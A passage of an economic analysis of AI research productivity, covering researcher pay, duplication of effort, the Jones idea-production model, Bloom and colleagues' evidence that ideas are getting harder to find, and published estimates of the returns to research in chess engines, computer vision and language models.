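Employers have a strong reason to judge individual ability correctly, so their offers are another kind of evidence. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Average pay has also risen steeply. OpenAI's UK company spent about £2.3 million on each of its 110 employees in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Anthropic spends more than $100,000 a month on each employee (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). These averages cover all staff,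 so they are a poor guide to what a typical researcher earns.

The large offers are good evidence that companies don't regard researchers as interchangeable, but weaker evidence of how much researchers differ, because the value of an idea depends on how much computing it is applied to. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A method that cut that by 1% would save about $89 million in six months. A company might therefore pay tens of millions of dollars for someone only slightly more likely than the next candidate to find such a method. If its computing budget doubled, it could afford to pay the same person twice as much.

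Much of the pay is also in shares. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's spending on personnel rose 486% in a year, with share awards adding $1.9 billion to the increase and cash pay adding $510 million. The company linked both to the growth in its staff. But a rising share price can also make an award worth more even if nothing about the recipient has changed.

Even when a researcher's pay is accurate, it measures what they add to one company. A company may pay a great deal to hire a rival's best engineer because the loss slows the rival down, but that does nothing for the field. When a researcher publishes an idea that every laboratory adopts, no single employer has a reason to pay for the whole benefit. Pay can therefore overstate or understate a researcher's contribution to AI progress, and it isn't obvious which error is larger.

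### The supply of new researchers

High pay should attract more people, though training them takes years. Yet in the United States, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes.

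The immediate effect on AI research is probably small. Most computer science students become programmers, and a student who started a degree in 2026 and went on to a doctorate would not finish until the mid-2030s. The fall in graduate enrolment would affect research sooner. Laboratories can also recruit from mathematics and physics, or from other countries.

Fewer entry-level jobs may matter more. About a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers said in an April 2026 survey that they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), another Chinese account of the company's report. Total technical staff kept growing, so the reduced hiring mainly affected beginners. If other companies also hire fewer beginners, they will all compete for experienced people while training fewer new ones.

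### Two teams, one idea

Even a perfect count of equally able researchers would overstate research effort if some of them did the same work. When two teams pursue the same idea and both succeed, they count twice in the headcount and once in the progress. Economists allow for this with the duplication parameter, λ:

rate of discovery ∝ R<sup>λ</sup>

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If λ is 1, four times as many researchers make discoveries four times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make them only twice as fast, because 4<sup>0.5</sup> = 2. The field would then need 16 times as many researchers to make discoveries four times as fast.

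Such a number could come from teams testing the same ideas. If there are 100 promising ideas and each team picks one at random, ten teams will cover between nine and ten different ideas on average, and 20 teams will cover about 18, so doubling the number of teams nearly doubles the result. But 100 teams will cover only about 63 ideas, and 200 teams about 87. This second doubling adds just 37%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. Duplication therefore gets worse as a field becomes crowded, unless the stock of promising ideas grows with it. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming that λ is constant.

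It also depends on what the teams know about each other. If they published their plans, 100 teams could test all 100 ideas, but if they kept even their failures secret, they would repeat each other's mistakes. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may catch an error or make a method work where the first gave up. Still, greater openness should generally raise λ, so the contributions of headcount and sharing depend on each other.

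Large organisations have other inefficiencies that economists often include in the same parameter. Anthropic's employees spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and its technical staff 16% more, according to 凤凰网. The company attributes this to the importance of trust and accountability between people.

There is little direct evidence on the size of λ in AI because the standard model contains a second unknown, the difficulty parameter β, which describes how much harder progress becomes as methods improve. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. If effort and efficiency both grow 2.4-fold a year, for example, the model fits perfectly whether λ and β both equal 1 or both equal 0.5. But if the number of researchers suddenly doubled, discoveries would come twice as fast in the first case and only 41% faster in the second.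 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore estimates only combinations of the parameters.

Separating the effect of duplicated work from those of computing power and of ideas getting harder to find would require a sudden change in the number of researchers that was unrelated to how well research was going. AI laboratories have grown steadily, so their growth doesn't include such a change. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey considered a hypothetical one, but the elasticity of about 0.4 implied by their median answer combines all three effects.

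## Why ideas get harder to find, and what that does and does not imply

The difficulty parameter β comes from the model of research that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. R is research effort and λ is the duplication parameter. The constant δ covers anything else that makes a field fast or slow. The last term describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones.

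Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

Romer's model is the special case in which β is 0 and λ is 1, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers, but not enough to keep percentage growth steady. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount every year. If β is above 1, the amount the team adds shrinks each year.

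### Why steady growth needs more and more research

Suppose β and λ are both 1, and a laboratory's 100 researchers raise efficiency from 1 to 2 in their first year. The same 100 researchers will raise it to 3 in the second year and 4 in the third, so annual growth falls from 100% to 50% and then 33%. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the laboratory would need 200 researchers in the second year and 400 in the third.

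The general rule follows from the second equation. The growth rate stays constant only if R<sup>λ</sup> rises as fast as A<sup>β</sup>. If research effort grows at a rate g<sub>R</sub> and technology at a rate g<sub>A</sub>, this requires λ × g<sub>R</sub> = β × g<sub>A</sub>, or:

g<sub>A</sub> = (λ/β) × g<sub>R</sub>

If β is above zero and research effort stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year, and its growth rate falls toward zero.

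The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. When effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort. A positive β means that growth needs rising effort, but how much growth that effort produces depends on r.

### Measuring research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the "effective" number of researchers working on it.

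Bloom and colleagues usually estimate the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If a laboratory spends $50 million in a year when such men earn $100,000, it counts as having 500 effective researchers, even if much of the money went on equipment. This method gives less weight to less able researchers if employers pay them less. Partly for that reason, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results. They also tried 3/4, and research productivity still fell.

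Their 2017 working paper gives these results:

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
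| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |

The crop figures count only research on seeds. When the researchers added work on pesticides and other crop protection, the declines were smaller, and research productivity for cotton rose. For cancer and heart disease, they measured effort by the number of published clinical trials. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per cancer trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one, although it had risen during the previous decade.

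The number of new drugs approved per effective researcher also fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

The firm data are weaker evidence, because sales can rise for many reasons besides new ideas. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. But when the researchers relaxed that rule, they still found a six- to eightfold decline.

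The published version (2020) has the same main finding, and a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund found the pattern outside the United States too, according to the blog Nintil. The economist Matt Clancy sums up the evidence in his title, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

If a technology grows at a steady rate, research productivity must fall by the same factor that effort rises. The 18-fold fall for chips therefore reflects the 18-fold rise in effort and is not a separate problem. In the US economy as a whole, rising effort lowered research productivity by a factor of 23, while slower growth lowered it by less than a factor of 2.

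### Twenty-one doublings of chip density for four doublings of effort

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. From 1971 to 2014, that makes about 21.5 doublings, or a three-million-fold increase. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, or about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count.

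The table of β gives the same answer. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year (continuously compounded) while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. With λ at 1, r is 1/0.2, or about five.

Doubling the number of transistors in two years came to require 18 times as much research effort, yet chip research remained an extremely good investment. For the US economy, a β of 3.4 means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only 23%. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole because the chip industry expanded its research faster. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make that expansion worthwhile.

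The return depends on whose research one counts. Under the narrowest industry-wide definition, research effort rose 8-fold, which gives about seven doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. Under the broadest, it rose 26-fold, which gives between four and five. Advances in other fields, such as materials science, may also have helped chip designers, in which case these figures overstate the return on the industry's own research.

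We can also use the equation to estimate what would have happened with fewer researchers. If λ is 1 and research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors would have doubled about 10 times by 2014 instead of 21.5 times. By the end, each doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

Halving the number of researchers throughout the period would have slowed progress less. There would still have been about 17 doublings, and the chips of 2014 would have resembled the real chips of 2004. This delay of about ten years is roughly the time the industry took to double its research effort. As long as growth is steady, the delay equals that doubling time in the long run for any values of λ and β, because a field with half the researchers has the research effort that the full field had one doubling time earlier.

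If AI research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, as headcount estimates for leading laboratories suggest, then under this rule a field with half the effort would eventually run only about nine and a half months behind. If part of that growth comes from computing power rather than people, halving only the number of people would cause an even shorter delay. But the rule assumes that effort keeps growing at the same rate, which no field can sustain forever.

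Bloom and colleagues calculate that US research effort has to double every 13 years to keep economic growth constant. Countries have increased research effort by training more researchers and moving more people into research. Both have limits, which is one reason economists are interested in whether machines could do research.

### Used-up ideas and longer training

A positive β means that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't explain why. The simplest explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. If a field has a fixed stock of useful ideas, the ones left will then be mostly difficult, however well its researchers are trained.

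New technologies can replenish the stock of ideas left to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found a surge of unusually influential US patents around the computer and internet boom of the late 1980s and 1990s, followed by a fall. They connect this to earlier theories in which applied research gradually exhausts a technology until basic research opens up another. The productivity of cancer research also rose and then fell, which looks more like this pattern than a steady decline. β may therefore be an average over periods when ideas were getting easier to find and longer periods when they were getting harder.

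In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones proposed a different explanation, known as the burden of knowledge. As a field advances, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. They can study for longer or specialize, and specialists need larger teams to cover the same range of knowledge. Jones found that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were growing, as would be expected if his explanation were right.

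Longer training can raise the number of researchers a field needs even if there are as many good ideas as ever. Suppose a researcher has 40 years between starting a degree and retiring. Lengthening training from 5 years to 10 cuts the time left for research from 35 years to 30, so the field needs about 17% more people to get the same number of research years. This is small beside the 18-fold increase in chip research, so longer training can't fully explain that increase. Specialization might add to the effect, because people in larger teams have to spend more time coordinating. However, Fort and colleagues point out that Jones did not connect the changes in age and team size to economic growth in his data.

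It matters which explanation is right, because openness reduces only the burden of knowledge. A good textbook or a well-documented program lets newcomers reach the limits of existing knowledge sooner. It may also help people use up the remaining easy ideas faster.

Other causes would produce the same numbers. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more on "defensive" research, meant to protect their market position. Fort and colleagues cite work from 2024 suggesting that research draws in less suitable people as it expands. Average productivity would then stop falling once research stopped taking a growing share of workers. Lower pay for weaker researchers would remove some of this effect from Bloom and colleagues' figures, but only if wages track ability closely.

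### Is percentage growth the right yardstick?

In *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the working paper, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) questioned the word "harder". He accepted that research productivity falls when measured as percentage growth per researcher, but asked why that should be the benchmark. He also thought it unsurprising that innovations add less to the well-being of people who are already much richer. He said he needed to think about it more.

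The choice of benchmark greatly affects measured research productivity in chips. By 2014, the industry was adding about three million times as many transistors to a chip each year as in 1971, with 18 times as many effective researchers. In absolute terms, annual output per effective researcher was roughly 165,000 times as high.

Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording. They define an idea as a percentage improvement because many theories of growth do so, and they say a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their test is fair to those theories, which assume that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate.

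Measuring absolute rather than percentage gains also doesn't eliminate the decline in research productivity in the other fields. Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so a 1% improvement added about twice as many bushels in 2015 as in 1960, far too little to offset a 23-fold increase in research on corn and soybeans. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues already used absolute measures, such as the number of new drugs and the years of life saved, and research productivity still fell.

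For AI training, a percentage is the more natural measure of efficiency gains, because halving the compute needed is as useful as doubling the number of chips, however efficient the starting method is. A laboratory estimating the value of another researcher would therefore learn little from knowing that absolute efficiency gains have grown.

### Scarcer ideas or weaker markets

A more serious objection is that, in much of their data, Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than observing them directly. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who keep developing better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because trying a new seed is risky. Yields would stagnate and research would look unproductive, even though the breeders were as inventive as ever.

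Fort and colleagues therefore studied the two steps separately, first from research spending to patents and then from patents to growth. They matched patents to almost all private US firms with employees between 1977 and 2021. Overall, growth in sales per worker was fairly flat while research spending roughly tripled, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about 50%.

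Patents per dollar fell among firms listed on the stock market. Most earlier studies relied on these firms, but they have become less representative. Manufacturers' share of the patents fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, as firms in services and information became more important.

Fort and colleagues also found that additional research spending came to produce more patents. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.5% more patents, compared with almost 5% more by the 2010s. After allowing for changes in research effort, they found a clear fall in patenting for all firms in only two of 18 versions of the analysis. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken either. The decline was in the growth that patents and employment did not explain, particularly after 2002.

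Patents are a questionable measure of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret and many patents are worth very little. Fort and colleagues tried to account for this by looking at how often other firms cited each patent, and at "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Per research dollar, both measures were higher at the end of the period than at the start. Fort and colleagues also argue that if patents had become less valuable, the link between patents and growth should have weakened.

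Even so, their results are weaker evidence against a positive β than the title suggests. If each patent improves technology by a fixed percentage, as ideas do in Bloom and colleagues' definition, then a steady number of patents per researcher implies that β is about zero. But Fort and colleagues' own version of the Jones equation treats patents as dA/dt, the absolute addition to knowledge. In that equation, with λ at 1, patents per researcher should rise whenever β is below 1. A rising ratio is therefore evidence against the β of 3.4 for the US economy but compatible with the 0.2 for chips. The larger response to extra spending doesn't determine β either, because it concerns what one firm gains from doing more research at a given time, which is closer to λ.

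Other research suggests that competition is partly to blame. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that American manufacturers' research had a growing effect on their productivity between 1976 and 2018. It also found that research results were becoming obsolete faster, and it found signs of sharply rising technological rivalry. A firm may therefore find plenty of good ideas but lose much of the benefit when a competitor overtakes it. Asterisk emphasizes a different problem, citing evidence that individual firms' productivity has grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms have gained market share at the expense of more productive ones.

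These arguments work best for the US economy and for listed firms, where sales and productivity depend on many things besides research. They do little to explain the results for chips, where Bloom and colleagues counted transistors. Whatever the weaknesses in the market, the industry used 18 times as much research to keep doubling the number of transistors every two years.

Algorithmic efficiency is closer to transistor counts than to sales. A company that discovers a better training method can use it in its next run without persuading any customers, so a fall in the rate of improvement per researcher would be hard to blame on markets. The objection has more force against predictions about AI's effect on the wider economy. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies it to the hope that AI will serve as an army of researchers. If firms already have good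 ideas but struggle to turn them into growth, a much larger supply of ideas may raise living standards less than the Jones equation predicts.

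## What one more doubling of research effort buys in AI

The condition for steady growth in Jones's model, λ × g<sub>R</sub> = β × g<sub>A</sub>, can be rearranged to give the returns to research:

r = λ/β = g<sub>A</sub>/g<sub>R</sub>

An analyst can therefore calculate r from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, without knowing λ or β. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, their continuously compounded growth rates are 1.10 and 0.69, and r is the ratio of the two, about 1.6. Each doubling of effort then yields about 1.6 doublings of efficiency, a threefold gain.

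The formula depends on steady growth. Without that assumption, the model's equation has this solution:

A(t)<sup>β</sup> = A(0)<sup>β</sup> + β × δ × (R<sup>λ</sup> added up from time 0 to t)

Efficiency depends on all the research done so far, so a laboratory that doubles its staff won't immediately double its efficiency. If effort grows steadily for long enough, the right-hand side eventually grows at λ × g<sub>R</sub>. The left-hand side grows at β × g<sub>A</sub>, and setting the two rates equal gives the simple ratio again, g<sub>A</sub>/g<sub>R</sub> = λ/β.

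If growth isn't steady, the ratio can be badly wrong. In the earlier example of 100 researchers who add the same amount of efficiency every year, λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1. But the number of researchers isn't growing, so the ratio divides efficiency's growth rate by zero and gives infinity. In general, the ratio overstates r when methods are improving faster than the growth in effort could sustain, and understates it when they are improving more slowly.

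### A chess engine with good records

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested the ratio on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into savings in computing time, counting 100 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, as about one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform that checks whether a proposed change makes Stockfish stronger.

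Efficiency grew by about 55% a year and testing by about 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting a version of the full equation to 255 observations gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

The fitted values of λ and β, 0.39 and 0.48, help explain the gap. With those values, testing growth of 23% a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish improved much faster than that, partly because of a jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fitted model allows for occasional jumps, while simple division attributes all of the growth to increased testing.

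The chess data also provide a rare separate estimate of λ, 0.39, which means that twice as many tests produce progress about 31% faster. This was possible because testing and efficiency did not rise in step. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, research effort and productivity rose almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of those data are worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not rule out that this measure of research effort had no effect on US productivity. They could rule out the equivalent for Stockfish, because a result this strong would turn up only about 0.4% of the time if testing had no effect.

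This evidence is still modest. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case those ideas would cause both the testing and the progress. The number of tests also depends on computing power as well as human effort, since the same developers could run more tests with more machines. Even so, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate more weight than estimates for other kinds of software because the chess data are much better.

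### Fields with one number each

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by the number of authors publishing on each subject in the OpenAlex catalogue. Since one growth rate can't determine all the parameters of the model, they began with a very broad range of possible values (for r, 90% of it lay between 0.03 and 37) and narrowed it using the data. The median estimates were:

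- 1.44 for computer vision;
- 1.58 for reinforcement learning, where they measured how much experience a system needs rather than how much compute;
- 3.54 for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once;
- 1.08 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization.

Returns to research effort (r) can be high even when progress is slow. SAT solvers doubled in efficiency every two years, while computer vision algorithms took nine months. But the number of authors doubled roughly every eight years for SAT solvers and every 13 months for vision, so each doubling of authors went with far more progress on SAT solvers.

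The two-year figure is a rough estimate. It combines the usual doubling time for Moore's law with a remark in another paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

The vision estimate depends heavily on who counts as a vision researcher. Erdil and colleagues included only papers that OpenAlex classed under both computer vision and deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). They note that when a field is new, a narrow measure often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Counting everyone who worked on computer vision would probably give slower growth in effort, and so a higher r.

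### Papers, or staff and chips

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended this work to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) and measured research effort in two ways.

One measure was the number of papers. This gives prolific researchers more weight than counting authors does, which is an advantage if they also contribute more. For language models, the count covered papers that OpenAlex classes under both natural language processing and deep learning, and it gave an r of 1.89 (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21). The same approach gave 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) for computer vision.

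But papers miss much of the work done inside AI companies, so they also combined the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their figures, as continuously compounded annual rates, are:

- 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, or a threefold gain per year;
- 1.3 for compute, or 3.7-fold;
- 0.85 for staff, or 2.3-fold.

To combine compute and staff, they needed to know how much each contributes to research. They assumed that markets are competitive, in which case an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. A laboratory that could get more research by moving a dollar from salaries to chips would do so, until the last dollar spent on each was equally useful. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes the compute share 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company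 and a wider range of research spending, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took the average, 0.67. Research effort therefore grew at:

g<sub>R</sub> = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, half the figure from counting papers. Both calculations are for language models and use similar rates of efficiency growth, so most of the difference must come from how they measure effort, since OpenAI grew faster than the research literature did.

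The compute weight has little effect on r, which falls only from 0.99 to 0.93 as the weight rises from 0.59 to 0.75. But spending shares may not be the right weights. For example, if OpenAI could not buy as many chips as it wanted, extra compute would have been worth more than its share of the budget suggests.

The growth rates are also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency growth, so they assumed a constant rate, although they suspect that reasoning models may have sped up progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, Ho's best guess in 2026, the same calculation would give an r of 2. Counting only the gains that don't depend on scale, about 9% a year, would give an r below 0.1.

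### Comparing the published estimates

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also uses the simple ratio, dividing its average rate of efficiency growth (0.92) by the growth rate of staff alone (0.86). This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Most of that uncertainty comes from the efficiency estimates. With staff growth fixed at 0.86, the paper's range of efficiency estimates would put r between about 0.5 and 2.3. With efficiency growth fixed at 0.92, the range for staff growth would move r only between 0.8 and 1.4.

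Two other estimates rely more on judgement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, starts with the field estimates above and adds a rough one for algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. Eth and Davidson argue that efficiency figures leave out much progress. Prompting, fine-tuning and running models faster might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities plausibly by another factor of two. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4, or about half that if computing power stopped growing.

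Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start with 1.4, the figure for computer vision. They double it because more efficient training also lets a developer build a more capable model with the same chips. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of AI systems at work. Small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Allowing for improvements after training brings r to 4. They then reduce it to 1.2, mostly to account for fixed computing power and partly because they expect returns to get worse by 2030. Their range runs from a third of this figure to three times it.

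| Source | Field and measure of effort | r | Range | Gain from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess, tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | 1.8× |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) | 2.7× |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | 2.4× |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | 3.7× |
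| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – | 1.9× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Language models, laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | 2.1× |
| Davidson and Houlden | Judgement, with computing power fixed | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (chosen) | 2.3× |
| Forethought | Judgement, several fields | – | 1–4 (best guess) | 2–16× |

The central estimates don't all measure the same thing, though they look fairly close. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is a forecast for a world in which computing power has stopped growing, so its similarity to the 1.26 for computer vision is largely a coincidence. The last two rows also count improvements in ability, while the others count only efficiency.

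The estimates are also not independent. Both vision estimates, and the starting point of Davidson and Houlden's, are based on Erdil and Besiroglu's doubling time for efficiency. Their interval for it is 4 to 25 months, which by itself would allow any r from about 0.5 to 3.3 if the number of authors doubled every 13 months. Tadepalli also bases his figure for staff growth partly on Ho and Whitfill's. If either input is wrong, several rows of the table are wrong in the same direction.

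The separate estimates of λ also give reason for caution. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues got a median λ of 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic. They hope the data can still determine the ratio of λ to β reasonably well, even though it can't determine each one separately.

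### Research done outside the laboratory

OpenAI's researchers read other people's papers. If an academic publishes an idea and OpenAI uses it to halve its training costs, the efficiency figure includes the improvement, but a measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out the academic's work. Ho and Whitfill consider such knowledge spillovers a serious problem for their estimates.

Counting papers only partly solves the problem. A count of language papers includes academics but leaves out other branches of AI. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which let a signal skip some of a network's layers, and this technique owes a lot to computer vision. But adding every vision paper would include much work that never helped language models. Adding academic research to the OpenAI measure is also difficult, because nobody has good figures for how much computing power academics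 have used over the years.

A small, constant amount of missing effort might not matter much. Missing effort biases r when it grows at a different rate, and outside research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI more than doubled its stock of compute in a year and that AI companies were almost doubling their staff annually. Private companies also own a growing share of large computing clusters, and academics produce a shrinking share of notable models. Including outside research would therefore lower g<sub>R</sub> and raise r.

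A hypothetical case shows roughly how large this bias could be. Suppose outside effort has grown by 18% a year, like submissions to NeurIPS, which is a continuously compounded rate of 0.17. Suppose also that it makes up a quarter of the research effort behind OpenAI's progress, and OpenAI's own staff and compute make up the rest. Total effort then grows at 0.75 × 1.15 + 0.25 × 0.17, or about 0.9, and r rises from 0.96 to 1.2. If outside work makes up half, r is about 1.7. A share of just over 5% would be enough to raise r to 1.

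But this higher r is the return to doubling all research, inside and outside the company. If outside work is half of the total and OpenAI doubled only its own effort, it would gain about 0.83 doublings of efficiency, compared with 0.96 if outside work contributed nothing. So the more a laboratory learns from others, the more an estimate based on its own inputs understates the returns to research as a whole and overstates what the laboratory could achieve by expanding alone.

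The main counterargument is that many outside ideas may be of little use. Most academics can't test a method at the scale of a frontier model, and Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that it is unclear whether innovations from outside the major companies will work at that scale. If most of them fail, outside research deserves a small weight, and the bias from leaving it out is also small. However, a laboratory can benefit greatly from one good paper even if a thousand others are useless. The objection applies less to work at rival companies, which have the chips to test their ideas at scale. Leaving out their work probably biases r less anyway, because some of those companies have grown about as fast as OpenAI.

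### People and compute in the same number

If r is above 1, AI systems doing their own research could keep speeding up progress, but none of these estimates settles whether it is. The best data, from chess, give a figure slightly below 1, and most of the central estimates for AI are slightly above it. Every interval includes 1 except the one for language papers, which starts at 1.07.

The estimates do suggest that research has had higher returns in AI than in the economy as a whole, where Erdil and colleagues put r at about 0.25. At that rate, doubling research effort raises productivity by 19%. Returns to research on computer chips have been far higher than either, with an r of about five. The comparison with the wider economy would fail only if most of the measured gains in AI efficiency came from larger training runs rather than research.

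That possibility is hard to exclude, because dividing one growth rate by another assumes that effort caused the progress. The calculation gives a plausible r for any two things that grew together. Of the studies in the table, only the chess study tested whether effort made a difference, and the effort in that study consisted of computer tests. Epoch AI warns that software and hardware have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas.

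For the same reason, a laboratory can't work out from r alone what it would gain by hiring. Doubling OpenAI's staff without buying more chips would eventually raise efficiency 2.5-fold if progress depended entirely on staff, but only by about a quarter with Ho and Whitfill's weights.

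## Whether more researchers help without more computing power

Hiring researchers gives a laboratory more ideas but no more computing power to test them. If the laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, hiring adds little. Hiring may add a lot if chips are idle or if the new researchers can learn more from each experiment.

Economists describe such cases with a production function, an equation that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu use this one:

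R = (γK<sup>s</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>s</sup>)<sup>1/s</sup>, where s = 1 − 1/σ

R is research effort, K is experimental compute and L is the number of researchers. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K<sup>γ</sup> × L<sup>1−γ</sup>, known as the Cobb-Douglas function.

Suppose people and compute start out equally important, so γ is 0.5 and K and L are both 1. If the laboratory keeps the same chips and changes only its staff, research effort is multiplied by:

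| σ | Half the staff | Twice the staff | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 0.73 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

σ makes little difference to the effect of halving or doubling the staff, except in the extreme case of fixed proportions. The weight γ matters more for changes of that size. σ becomes important when labour grows far faster than compute. If σ is 0.5, adding researchers without more compute can at most double research effort.

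Some studies avoid the question by assuming one extreme or the other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes, partly for simplicity, that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so hiring more researchers adds nothing in its model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experimental compute out, though it acknowledges that a shortage could hold back progress.

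### One history, two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assume that each company buys its research as cheaply as it can. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, the company should use more compute per employee, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Here w is average pay and p is the price of compute. They fitted this equation to 27 firm-years (one company in one year) between 2014 and 2024, allowing for permanent differences between the companies. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes.

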